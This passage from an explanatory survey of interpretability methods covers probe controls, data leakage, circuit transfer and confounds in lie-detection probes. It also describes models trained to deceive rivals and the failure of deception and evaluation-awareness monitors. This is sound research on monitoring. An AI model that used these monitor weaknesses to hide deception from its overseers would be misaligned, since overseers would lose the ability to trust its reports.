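These scores come from sentences outside the training set, but the probes could still predict random labels because most words in those sentences had also appeared in the roughly 40,000 training sentences. The three probes were almost equally accurate on the real labels, so that accuracy alone would not have shown how much the largest one could memorise.

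Hewitt and Liang tried six ways of limiting a probe's capacity. Shrinking the hidden layer and penalising large weights could both raise selectivity with little loss of accuracy. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the probe during training, was the most popular method at the time but did not reliably help. Considering selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may be more accurate on the first layer because each word's identity is easier to read there.

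Other researchers accept the need for a control but criticise this one. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb, but has only one category in the control task. The two tasks therefore differ in more than whether the labels are meaningful. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 74.48% on random labels, making it the least selective of those tested, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. It questions the assumption that success on random labels comes from the probe alone. The activations contain each word's identity, which is most of what the control task requires.

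A control is more informative if it targets the shortcut a probe is likely to take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would lead to success when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. To control for this, the researchers shuffled the labels among activations from the same position, which kept each position's success rate but removed any other pattern. All 50 probes in the main analysis did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in one model and 0.263 in another.

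Description-length probing measures how much information a probe needs in order to learn a task. A sender must transmit the labels to a receiver who already has the activations. In one version, both train the same probe on the first few labels, use its predictions to compress the next batch, and then retrain on everything sent so far. If a simple rule predicts the labels, the probe soon learns it and the rest of the message is short. If each word is instead randomly assigned one of 45 categories, nothing predicts the category of a new word, so sending it takes up to log₂ 45 ≈ 5.5 bits. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) applied this measure to Hewitt and Liang's data and a probe that had shown low selectivity. It argues that, unlike selectivity, description length doesn't require researchers to tune the probe's size first.

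### SAE probes against ordinary ones

Researchers can also limit a probe by letting it use only a few SAE latents. If each latent matches one concept, a probe that uses 16 of them should be less able to fit noise than one that uses thousands of raw activations, especially when training examples are scarce. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this idea in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) on 113 classification datasets, mainly with Google's Gemma-2-9B.

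For each dataset, they found the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes and trained a linear probe on them. They compared these probes with five ordinary methods that used the raw activations. They chose the best method for each dataset on validation data and reported its AUROC on separate test data, once with the SAE probes among the candidates and once without. Choosing by test score would have made the comparison unfair, because adding candidates could not have lowered the result.

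With plenty of balanced training data, the selection picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. Adding SAE probes also made no meaningful difference with small training sets or unbalanced classes. Ordinary linear probes did better on average than SAE probes when some training labels were wrong or the test examples differed in kind from the training examples. In one of these tests, a latent detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences, but only 0.64 on their French translations.

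The comparison also depended on how strong the ordinary methods were. SAE probes that used only the last token of each prompt beat the ordinary methods on 2.2% of datasets. On a subset of 60 datasets, SAE probes that used every token beat ordinary last-token methods on 19.6%, but this fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could also use every token. Kantamneni and colleagues suggest that a weak baseline may explain an earlier, more favourable result from Anthropic, which also rested on a single dataset.

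Their design was not perfectly neutral. They used layer 20 because ordinary probes did best there, but narrowed down the SAEs partly by average test score, which favours the SAE probes. The SAEs also date from 2023 and 2024, so later ones could do better. Still, the result is good evidence against assuming that a probe with readable inputs overfits less.

### Maps that fit any algorithm

Interventions can also overfit if the researcher optimises them. In ordinary activation patching, the researcher chooses which activations to swap. A more flexible method starts with a hypothetical algorithm and trains a map to find where the network stores each of the algorithm's variables.

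For the sentence about Mary and John, the algorithm might have one internal variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person mentioned. John gives the drink and is mentioned second, so the value is "second" and the algorithm outputs "Mary". If the experimenter changes the value to "first", the algorithm outputs "John". To test whether the network works this way, the experimenter takes the activation h from this sentence and the activation s from a sentence in which the first person gives something. A trainable map φ turns each activation into a new list of numbers. The experimenter computes

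h′ = φ⁻¹(φ(h), with some of its numbers replaced by those in φ(s)),

puts h′ into the network and checks whether the answer changes to "John". The share of such swaps that give the algorithm's answer is the interchange intervention accuracy. Training adjusts φ to raise it. If it ends up high, researchers commonly conclude that the network implements the algorithm, a relationship they call causal abstraction.

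Most researchers restrict φ to linear maps, such as rotations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without any restriction, some map will fit any algorithm for a task perfectly to any network that performs the task. The proof makes four further assumptions:

- The possible inputs form a list, finite or infinite, as texts do.
- Every layer gives different inputs different activations.
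- In every layer, some activation can produce each possible output.
- The network has enough room to lay out the algorithm's steps in order.

The reason is similar to the one behind Cover's theorem. Since every input has its own activation, a flexible enough map can identify the input and rearrange the activations case by case until every swap gives the required answer. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting. Their theorem guarantees that the map exists, but not that training can find it or that a trained map will work on new inputs.

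In practice, training often found such maps. Sutter and colleagues used the Mary and John task with small Pythia models. A non-linear map fitted the algorithm to models too small to have learned the task, and fitted it perfectly to models with random weights. The test sentences were not in the map's training set, but the names in them were. When the researchers used different names for training and testing, the map failed on the random network, which showed that it had memorised names. On the fully trained network, a linear map did reasonably well and the non-linear map still worked perfectly, so it had learned something about the network.

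The amount of training data also mattered. In another experiment, a small network took two pairs of items and output "true" if the items matched in both pairs or in neither. Sutter and colleagues tried to fit an algorithm that only stores the first item. With 1,000 training examples, the map could memorise them and reached more than 99% on those same examples. With 1,280,000, which was too many to memorise, it never exceeded 55%, even on the training data.

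*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) accepts the theorem but denies that it makes causal abstraction useless. On this view, a network does implement every algorithm that some map can fit to it, but few of these facts explain much. A good explanation should also predict what the network will do on inputs nobody has tried. For example, if a child compares shapes and faces using a general notion of sameness, the child should also be able to compare arrows. The paper cites evidence that variables found with linear maps help predict how language models behave on altered versions of a task. (It also says that Sutter and colleagues found the maps strikingly hard to learn, but in their main experiments this was true of only one algorithm.)

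Another proposal, from *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability*, is to take hypotheses from established linguistic theory, such as the rules for vowel harmony. Researchers would then try fewer algorithms, but a flexible map could still fit a sensible linguistic rule to a network that doesn't use it.

Restricting φ to linear maps blocks the theorem, but it could also hide variables that the network stores in a non-linear way. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow. Testing on new names or new kinds of input doesn't settle that question, but it does catch maps that work only by memorising. (Linear subspaces have problems of their own, which belong with the confounds in interventions.)

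### Circuits that do not transfer

Researchers usually generate prompts for circuit studies by inserting names or objects into a template. A thousand such prompts may contain hundreds of names but only one sentence structure, so they cover very few of the ways to express the task.

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, created 32 variants of four common tasks. Variants of the task about objects in boxes, for example, included questions about the first object, the second and so on up to the eighth. For each variant, they found a circuit using 600 prompts and tested it on 200 others. They then tested each circuit on other variants of the same task. They counted a transfer as a failure if the circuit reproduced the model's behaviour on the new variant less well than that variant's own circuit did, by more than sampling noise could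 explain.

Across three models and 136 pairs of variants, the circuits transferred in both directions in 43 pairs, in only one direction in 86, and in neither in 7. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for the first object scored 0.93 on new prompts about that object and 0.27 on prompts about the eighth object, where a score of 1 means that the circuit fully reproduces the model's behaviour.

This circuit did not overfit the individual prompts, because it also worked on new prompts of the same kind. It supports a claim about how the model retrieves the first object, but it is overfitted as an explanation of how the model handles boxes in general.

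Rai and colleagues think the model uses different mechanisms for different variants, at least where neither circuit transfers. The cases where only one circuit transfers are less clear, because one mechanism may include the other. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found a sharper division in how GPT-2 Small matches verbs to singular or plural subjects. The templates fell into two groups, and circuits from different groups shared almost no connections. Wu and colleagues argue that nobody may ever find a complete circuit for such a task, since people can phrase it in countless ways.

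Some circuits do transfer to new data. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) describes another circuit for matching verbs to subjects, which also worked on held-out subjects and verbs. It scored 83% on the original template and between 81% and 88% on most altered versions, but did worse when an adverb was added before the verb.

*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tested the Mary and John circuit on two new kinds of prompt. According to the published description of its algorithm, the circuit should have failed on both, but it solved them, and most of its attention heads behaved as before. On the new prompts, the full model did worse than on the original ones, and the circuit no longer matched the model it was supposed to explain.

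### How to split the data

Random labels and random networks passed the held-out tests described above because the same words or names appeared in both the training and test sets. This is called leakage. Researchers often split their examples at random, which works if the examples are independent. If examples share a template, topic or name, a random split puts related examples in both sets.

Suppose the team with the lying detector has 20 scenarios, such as selling a used car or giving an alibi, with 20 replies for each. In half the scenarios every reply is a lie, and in the other half every reply is honest. A random split puts replies from every scenario into both the training set and the test set. The probe can then learn which scenarios go with lies and score close to 100% on the test set without detecting lying.

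In a grouped split, the team puts all the replies from a scenario in either the training set or the test set. If it holds out four scenarios, it has 80 test replies but only four independent cases. A probe that assigns a label to each scenario at random would get all four right one time in 16. The team can test on all 20 scenarios by dividing them into five sets of four and holding out each set in turn.

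How to group examples before splitting them into training and test sets depends on the claim. A team has to hold out topics to show that its probe works on new topics, and templates to show that it works on new phrasings. Splitting by template can leave the same names in both sets, so some claims require test data that is new in several respects.

Leakage can also happen before the data is split. If a team uses all its replies to pick the 16 latents that best separate lies from honest answers, the test replies have already influenced the probe. The test score will be too high even if the team then trains the probe's weights only on the training replies. Using all the replies to choose a layer causes the same problem.

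Nested cross-validation keeps such choices separate from the final score. With 32 layers and five sets of scenarios, it works like this:

1. Set aside one of the five sets.
2. For each layer, train a probe on three of the remaining sets and score it on the fourth. Repeat until each of the four has served as the test, and pick the layer with the best average.
3. Train a new probe for that layer on all four sets and score it once on the set put aside in step 1.
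4. Repeat the whole procedure with each of the other sets put aside, and average the five scores.

This requires training 645 probes, which takes little compute if they are linear. The layer may differ from round to round, so the average measures how well the whole procedure works rather than how well any one probe works.

Researchers can still overfit when they use nested cross-validation. If the average score disappoints them, they may rewrite the prompts or change the cleaning rules and run everything again. They therefore need a final test set that nobody uses until all the decisions are made. If they change the method after seeing the result on that set, it has become tuning data, and they need a new one.

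*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used a three-way data split to look for the part of an activation that stores the carried digit in addition. The researchers trained the intervention on 1,024 pairs of problems, used another 256 to choose among three training runs, and then fixed the intervention before scoring it on 64 test pairs. The part they found took up about half of the activation's 4,096 dimensions, which left plenty of room for overfitting. In two versions of the model, intervening on it changed the final answers as predicted only 1.6% and 12.5% of the time. Scores on the 256 pairs used for selection were also low, so the test confirmed a failure that was already visible. With only 64 test pairs, the 12.5% score represents eight successes and is compatible with a true rate from about 6% to 23%.

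### What a good held-out score shows

A high score on properly held-out data shows that an explanation captures some pattern that extends to other data of that kind, but not what the pattern is. *A small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a minimal example in which a system has two inputs and only the first affects its output. If the two inputs are equal in every test, an explanation that credits the second input will pass every time, including on held-out cases. It fails only when tested on unequal inputs.

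More data of the same kind can't solve this problem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that when several explanations fit the observed data equally well, their predictions for new data can differ without limit. The more candidate explanations a method searches, the more likely it is to return a wrong one that happens to fit. The paper recommends restricting which explanations are allowed for probes and SAEs, and using more targeted interventions when several mechanisms in a network could each produce the behaviour.

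Rai and colleagues demonstrated the problem by mixing prompts from two tasks, addition and the boxes, and searching for a single circuit. The resulting circuit scored 0.92 on held-out addition prompts and 0.70 on held-out box prompts, at least as good as circuits found for each task alone. But the addition circuit scored −0.17 on the boxes, and the box circuit scored 0.12 on addition, so the model seems to handle the two tasks differently. Nearly all the connections in the mixed circuit also appeared in one or both of the separate circuits. A researcher who didn't know about the mixture could have presented the mixed circuit as one mechanism because of its held-out scores.

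As with a confounded probe, researchers can tell which explanation is right only by testing on data for which the possible explanations predict different results. The "living room" latent's score of 0.99 was accurate for English sentences, and a larger English test set would have given a similar score. Kantamneni and colleagues translated the phrase into 15 other languages and found that the latent was most active on the English version and not active at all on the French one, so it was detecting an English phrase rather than the idea of a living room.

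## Confounds in probes: detecting something correlated with the concept

Careful data splitting prevents leakage but doesn't remove a confound, because the confound accompanies the intended concept in the training and test sets alike.

### Truth and obedience

Suppose a model's activations contain two yes-or-no facts about each reply: whether it is true (t = 1 or 0) and whether it obeys the instructions (c = 1 or 0). A linear probe turns them into a score,

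s = a × t + b × c,

and training chooses the weights a and b. If every true reply in the training data obeys and every false one disobeys, then c = t and s = (a + b) × t, so the data constrain only the sum of the weights. A probe with a = 1 and b = 0 detects truth, and one with a = 0 and b = 1 detects obedience, but they give every training example the same score. A million more examples of the same kind would not separate them.

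Training tends to give more weight to whichever property the network represents more strongly. If obedience shifts the activations twice as far as truth does, and in a perpendicular direction, the probe with the widest gap between the two groups gives obedience four times the weight of truth.

Now suppose the researcher tests the probe on replies where the two properties conflict, so that every true reply disobeys and every false one obeys. Then c = 1 − t and

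s = (a − b) × t + b.

If a is larger than b, true replies score higher and the AUROC is 1. If b is larger, the ranking reverses and the AUROC is 0, so the probe that gave obedience four times the weight would fall from a perfect score to 0. Real activations are noisy, so real scores usually fall in between. A high score on such a test shows that truth outweighs obedience in the probe, but obedience may still have some weight.

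### Earlier warnings

According to *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026), Levinstein and Herrmann found that early probes for true and false statements misclassified negated versions of their own training statements. The probes may have detected familiar pairings of words instead of truth. "Paris is not in France" is false but contains the same familiar pairing as "Paris is in France".

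According to *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Bürger and colleagues found that a probe trained only on affirmative statements mixes a general truth direction with one that reverses under negation. Adding negated statements to the training data separated the two.

Training without labels doesn't avoid confounds either. Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, examined methods that look for a direction on which a statement and its negation get opposite values. Truth has this property, but so do many other features. When they added a character's opinion to film reviews, the methods often found the opinion instead of the review's sentiment.

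### Fifteen personas with false beliefs

Most early probes used short factual statements that researchers had written. To test lie detectors on replies that models write themselves, von Klinski and colleagues had three language models play 15 personas with false beliefs, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from Orwell's *1984*. The final dataset has 1,486 questions on which a persona's beliefs conflict with the facts, such as whether the 1969 Moon landing took place on a film set. Each model answered every question once in character and once as an ordinary assistant, for a total of 8,916 responses. The dataset includes only questions that all three models answered falsely in character and truthfully as assistants. Von Klinski and colleagues counted a reply as a lie if it contradicted the model's answer as an assistant, even if the persona would believe the reply.

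They then tried eight earlier probes for truth, lies or deception, plus an adapted version of one. All were linear and differed mainly in their training data. On Llama 3.3 70B, most scored between 0.86 and 0.94 AUROC. These scores are weaker evidence of lie detection than they look, because every false answer came with a system prompt (instructions at the start of a conversation) that described a persona, and every true answer came with "You are a helpful assistant." A probe that responded only to the assistant prompt would have scored 1 without detecting any lies.

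To remove this clue, von Klinski and colleagues put both answers under the persona's prompt, as though the model had given both in character. One probe, which its developers had trained on the same facts after instructions to be honest or dishonest, fell from 0.862 to 0.438. Another, which reads the activations when the model answers the follow-up question "Did you lie?", fell from 0.901 to 0.328. Both now ranked lies above true answers more often than not.

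The true answers were now text the model would not have written in that conversation, and that alone might have lowered the probes' scores. To check, the experimenters put both answers under the ordinary assistant prompt, where the lies were the unnatural text. The "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.991 and the instruction-trained one 0.819, so unnatural text doesn't explain the collapse on its own. A better explanation is that under the persona's prompt, the true answer was less likely than the lie and went against the instructions.

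### Three tests that reverse a correlation

Von Klinski and colleagues built a small dataset for each of three suspected confounds. In each dataset, every false answer has the suspected property and every true answer lacks it.

To test for likelihood as a confound, the experimenters have the model play a quiz in which false answers earn points. After 16 rounds, most of them answered falsely, the model gives the false answer to the next question a higher probability than the true one. The experimenters confirmed this for all 100 pairs of answers.

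For persona belief, the prompt introduces a character such as Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13, and leaves the model free to agree or disagree with her. The false answer is the one Nora believes, so giving the true answer means disagreeing with her.

The compliance prompt requires the answer to 7 + 6 to be in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", breaks this rule, and the false answer, "[11]", follows it.

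The table gives the AUROC of every probe on Llama 3.3 70B. "Own prompts" means each answer appears under the prompt that produced it.

| What the probe learned from | Own prompts | Shared persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same statements in a chat (adapted version) | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
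| Facts after "honest" or "untruthful" instructions | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Facts after "honest" or "dishonest" instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a reason to lie or be honest | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
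| "Are you a helpful AI?", answered yes or no | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| "Are you being deceptive?", answered yes or no | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| Repaired probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Compliance confounded the probes most. Every earlier probe scored below 0.4 on it except the one built from "Are you being deceptive?", which had already ranked most answers in the wrong order under their own prompts. Several scored close to 0, meaning they ranked nearly every rule-following lie above the rule-breaking truths.

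This result is partly specific to Llama. On Google's Gemma 3 27B, the probe trained on true and false replies to the same prompt scored 0.989 for compliance, and on Gemma 4 31B the "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.990. The bracket test is also a narrow measure of obedience. On Llama, the same-prompt probe failed it almost completely (0.032) but did well under the shared persona prompt (0.901), where the true answer also goes against the instructions. Breaking a formatting rule evidently affects that probe differently from breaking character.

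### The repaired probe

Von Klinski and colleagues fixed the adapted version by changing its training data. They kept the true and false statements, including negated ones, and added questions with an instruction to answer wrongly. In one example, the system prompt is an instruction to answer "No" to every question, and the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training data include both answers and label "Yes" as honest. "No" follows the instruction and is also far more likely, with over 99% of the probability the model assigns to the two answers. A probe that relied on obedience or likelihood would therefore get these examples wrong.

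A version without any new topics did as well as the full one, so the improvement came from the questions with conflicting instructions. The score under the shared persona prompt rose from 0.885 to 0.976. This is better evidence than the perfect scores on the three reversed tests, because the team designed the training data against the confounds in those tests but included no personas.

On Gemma 3, the repaired probe scored 0.900 under the shared prompt but only 0.693 for a wizard from the Harry Potter books. Fictional personas were the hardest on all three models, possibly because the models' training data describe those worlds in great detail.

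Passing the three tests doesn't show that a probe is free of confounds. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored 1.000 for likelihood, 1.000 for persona belief and 0.990 for compliance, but only 0.171 under the shared persona prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that further confounds probably remain. When each answer appeared under its own prompt, the same probe had scored 1.000 and the repaired probe 0.964, so a team choosing a lie detector by that score would have picked the probe that fails under the shared prompt.

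### False alarms on honest text

Gupta and colleagues tested two published deception probes for Llama 3.3 70B on replies that contain falsehoods or deceptive lines but deceive nobody. One probe was trained on instructions to be honest or deceptive, and the other on role-play. In one test, the model plays an actor rehearsing a scene and recites the line "My grandmother had urgent surgery last week." In others, it answers sarcastically, plays a game of "wrong answers only", or translates somebody else's excuse into Spanish.

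Both probes labelled 87% to 100% of replies in the recital, sarcasm and wrong-answer tests as deceptive. They did better on translation and paraphrase, with false-alarm rates below 36%. When the model spoke as a medieval peasant, the role-play probe raised a false alarm on 96% of replies and the instruction probe on 4%. Both probes did fairly well when it spoke as an alien visiting Earth, but that test may be easier, since the alien in the printed example correctly names Russia as the largest country.

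Gupta and colleagues conclude that these probes respond to role-play, false statements or the topic of deception, but the researchers cannot tell which. They don't extend the conclusion to other probes or models.

The two teams define lying differently. Von Klinski and colleagues count a model as lying when it plays a medieval physician and recommends bleeding a feverish patient, because the model has learned that this is wrong and a user could come to harm. Gupta and colleagues count a model as honest when it plays a medieval peasant with false beliefs, because the role-play is open. No probe can satisfy both definitions, since falsehood is the target for one team and a confound for the other. A team therefore has to define its concept before it can list the confounds.

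### The prompts used in training

Many deception probes are trained on pairs of instructions. The model receives the same statement, such as one about the blue whale, once after being told to act as an honest person and once after being told to act as a deceptive one. The probe learns to distinguish the two conditions, which differ only in the instruction. Its developers leave out the last five tokens of the statement so that the probe can't rely on whether the statement is true.

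Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes of this kind on Gemma 2 9B, varying four choices. The wording of the instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in the probes' performance, the layer 2.7%, the set of facts 2.5% and the choice of tokens 0.6%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the wording explained 71.0%. These shares depend on how widely the researchers varied each choice (they tried only three layers, for example), but the gap is large.

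Natarajan and colleagues infer that the probes capture the intent to deceive, because changing the facts has little effect while changing the kind of deception in the instruction has a large one. But a probe that detected only some effect of the instruction's wording would give the same pattern. Natarajan and colleagues also built test sets for 16 kinds of deception. The probe trained for a given kind was among the best three in 8 of the 16 cases, where about three would be expected by chance, which somewhat favours their interpretation. However, the deceptive replies in those test sets also came from a model instructed to deceive in that particular way, so the probes could still be detecting the instruction.

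An example from Natarajan and colleagues suggests a confound with obedience. The model plays a Boeing spokesperson instructed to protect the company's reputation, and truthfully answers a question about software problems in the 737 MAX. The standard probe flagged the answer as deceptive. They suggest that the probe may treat the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* tests this kind of probe on inserted replies that state no answer and so can't be lies. The probes could still detect which instruction the model had received. Being told to deceive coincides with lying only if the model always lies when told to and never lies otherwise.

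The wording of a probe's prompts can reverse a conclusion about how models change with size. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, examined probes for evaluation awareness, a model's ability to distinguish tests from ordinary use. Researchers build such a probe by subtracting the average activation on ordinary prompts from the average on prompts that announce a test. Noël wrote six versions of each and combined them into 36 pairs around identical task text. On four Qwen2.5 models, 21 pairs suggested that larger models are more aware of tests, and 15 suggested that they are less aware. Two published studies had reported opposite trends, and both results fall within the range Noël found across wordings. Differences between the models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in the scores. Because the 36 pairs were deliberately varied, their range may overstate how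 much researchers' usual wordings differ, but a study that uses one pair can't show whether its trend depends on the wording.

### A truth probe that scores 0.006

*The Truth Was Never Gone* shows that a confound can make a truth probe score below chance on a model that has learned to deceive. Researchers sometimes see such scores and may conclude that the model has hidden the truth or stopped representing it. In the paper's main experiment, the prompt gives a language model a secret value, 0 or 1, which it should report truthfully to an ally and reverse for a rival. When a probe is trained on conversations with allies, the true value and the prescribed answer always match in its training data, which the paper calls perfect aliasing. In conversations with rivals the two are always opposite, so if the probe's AUROC for truth is x there, its AUROC for the prescribed answer is exactly 1 − x.

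The experimenter trained Gemma 2 9B with rewards until it lied to rivals every time. At the final layer, a probe trained on ally conversations scored 0.006 for truth on rival conversations, averaged over three training runs. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the activations still encoded the truth.

The second probe also had about twice as many training examples, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from separating the two labels. Since the prompt states the secret value, the probe might also have read a stored copy of it. In a harder version, the model had to work out the value by comparing two quantities. On a Gemma model instructed to deceive rivals, a probe trained on both kinds of conversation stayed at chance up to layer 16 and then reached 1.000, which is evidence against simple copying.

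Perfect aliasing doesn't always make a probe track the wrong thing. The experimenter compared two probes trained with different wordings of the instructions to Llama 3.1 8B. Both classified every held-out ally conversation correctly, but on the rival conversations one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986. As in the algebra above, the training data determine the sum of two weights but not how the probe divides it between them.

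### Benchmark formats and grassy fields

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, found that prompt format can confound probes for evaluation awareness. Researchers usually train these probes on benchmark questions, which are often multiple-choice, and ordinary chat messages. Devbunova trained one on Llama 3.1 8B, then had another model rewrite chat messages as benchmark questions. The probe classified 94.5% of the rewritten messages as tests, but none of the test prompts written in a conversational style.

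When Devbunova trained a probe on all four combinations of purpose and format, it wrongly flagged only 7.2% of the rewritten messages and recognised all the conversational tests. But the test examples came from the same four datasets as the training examples. All the conversational tests came from a single dialogue collection, so the probe could have learned to recognise that collection.

Probes on image models can also detect something correlated with the concept. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) studied concept vectors, the directions that probes learn for concepts such as "horse". They trained an ordinary probe on images with and without horses and collected images without horses that it wrongly labelled as containing one. They then trained a second probe to separate these false positives from other images without horses, so its training data contained no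 real horses. Averaged over 148 concepts, probes of this second kind still detected the real concept with 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for ordinary probes and 50% for guessing.

The two directions were also similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62 (1 means identical). Visualisations suggested that the ordinary "car" probe responded to roads and vegetation as well as cars. Some of the overlap may be legitimate. If the first probe misclassified cows as horses, the second could have learned to detect legs and hooves, which horses also have. The experiment shows that 81% accuracy is weak evidence that a probe detects horses, but it doesn't show how much of that accuracy comes from fields and fences.

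### Checks for confounds

As with confirmation bias, the easiest check is to write down rival explanations beforehand. Gupta and colleagues recommend listing two to five, such as role-play or confusion. For the imaginary lying detector, the list might include the instruction to lie, an unlikely answer, a fictional setting and the length of the reply.

Matched pairs hold the suspected confounds constant. The same-prompt probe in the table was trained on true and false replies to identical prompts, so it could not use the prompt to tell them apart. It was the only earlier probe to score at least 0.9 under the shared persona prompt on all three models. However, matching controls only for the features that are matched. The instruction pairs have identical statements, so a probe trained on them can learn only the difference in instruction.

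If a property can't be held constant, the team can vary it independently of the target. With 400 replies, it could collect 100 for each combination of true or false and obedient or disobedient. A smaller share of conflicting examples can be enough. Only a third of the repaired probe's training data had conflicting instructions. In the two-variable example, a probe that uses one threshold to separate true from false replies in both ordinary and conflicting examples must have a > b, and the gap between true and false replies is widest when b = 0.

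Such data can be hard to get. To train a probe on a model's spontaneous lies, a team must first find and label some, which is the task it wanted the probe for. The repaired probe was instead trained on conversations with ready-made true and false answers inserted, but nobody knows how well this training carries over to spontaneous lies.

Restricting which directions a probe can use may also help. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on role-played deception and tested it on reports about insider trading, where it scored 0.706. They then split the activations into 100 components and used a language model to judge, from example texts, which ones expressed something general about deception. A probe limited to 19 of these components scored 0.881. On another dataset, in which a model deliberately underperforms, the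 gain was smaller, from 0.606 to 0.662. The selection needed no examples from the new datasets, but the language model labelled components by their strongest examples, so it could make the mistakes described under confirmation bias.

Whatever data a probe was trained on, it should be tested on data where the correlation between the concept and the confound is reversed. The team should first measure the correlation to confirm that it is reversed, as von Klinski and colleagues did for likelihood. A probe that tracks only the confound will score near 0 on this test. If the correlation is only removed, the same probe will score 0.5, just like a probe that detects nothing. Neither test shows whether the model uses the direction the probe found, which requires an intervention.

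### Is a confounded probe good enough for monitoring?

A confounded probe can still be useful as an alarm. If lies and disobedience always go together in a company's product, a disobedience detector will catch the lies. Natarajan and colleagues provide some support for this. When they trained a probe on part of a deception dataset and tested it on the rest, it scored at least 0.993 on nine of ten datasets. They advise organisations to build probes for the particular threats they face. Gupta and colleagues accept that even weak evidence can justify monitoring and further investigation.

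A probe that detects something correlated with the concept works only while the correlation holds, and a change of setting can break it. In *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026), a linear probe scored 0.84 on a game in which a model lies about itself, but 0.13 on a dataset in which a model denies knowing how to do something hazardous. A probe trained on half of the second dataset, using activations from a follow-up question, scored 0.95 on the other half. The experiment doesn't identify the confound, but the first probe would have misled anyone who used it to detect that kind of lie.

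A confound can also make a probe much less useful by causing false alarms, though it hardly matters where the replies that trigger them are rare. Suppose a chat service produces 10,000 replies a day, of which 20 are lies and 500 are harmless fiction, sarcasm or recitation. A probe that flags 90% of the lies, 90% of those harmless replies and 1% of everything else would raise about 563 alarms a day, of which 18, or 3%, would be real. On a tax-advice service with the same number of replies and lies but no fiction, sarcasm or recitation, the probe would raise about 118 alarms a day, of which 15% would be real.

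A confounded probe can therefore be a reasonable monitor for a narrow product, as long as someone regularly labels a sample of real replies to check that the correlation still holds. The sample has to include replies that raised no alarm, because any missed lies will be among them. The case for using such a probe is weakest for the lies that worry safety researchers most. A probe that tracks disobedience may miss a model that lies because a fraudster told it to. It may also miss a model that follows every explicit instruction while misleading its user, and the company would have few labelled examples of such a model to test the probe on.

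## Confounds in interventions: what patching and ablation can get wrong

A probe can find information that a model never uses, so researchers also use interventions such as patching and ablation. Networks suit these experiments unusually well because a researcher can run the same prompt twice and change only one activation. If the output differs, that change caused the difference.

It is harder to say why the output changed. Setting an activation to zero removes the information it carried, but it may also put the model in a state that never occurs in ordinary use. Because these changes happen together, either could cause the damage. The lying-detector example had the same problem, since every lie came with an instruction to lie.

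### States the model never meets

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how easily patching produces unnatural activations. Suppose a model's natural activations are pairs of numbers that fill a circle of radius 1. Copying the first number of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle even though both original points lie on its edge. The same problem can arise with almost any other shape. Grant and colleagues also tested three common methods on language models, including SAE reconstructions and trained subspace patches, and all three moved activations away from the natural ones.

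This is often harmless, because later layers may ignore the direction in which the activation moved. But it can also activate a pathway that natural inputs never use. In one of Grant and colleagues' examples, a small network answers "A" if any of three hidden units is active. Class A inputs produce the activations (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and class B inputs produce (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The third unit is active only if

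h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄ > 0,

which is false for all four. The average difference between the classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first B activation gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), so the third unit receives 0.5 and the network answers "A". A researcher might conclude that the difference vector carries the class in the way the network normally represents it, although the answer came through a unit that no natural input activates.

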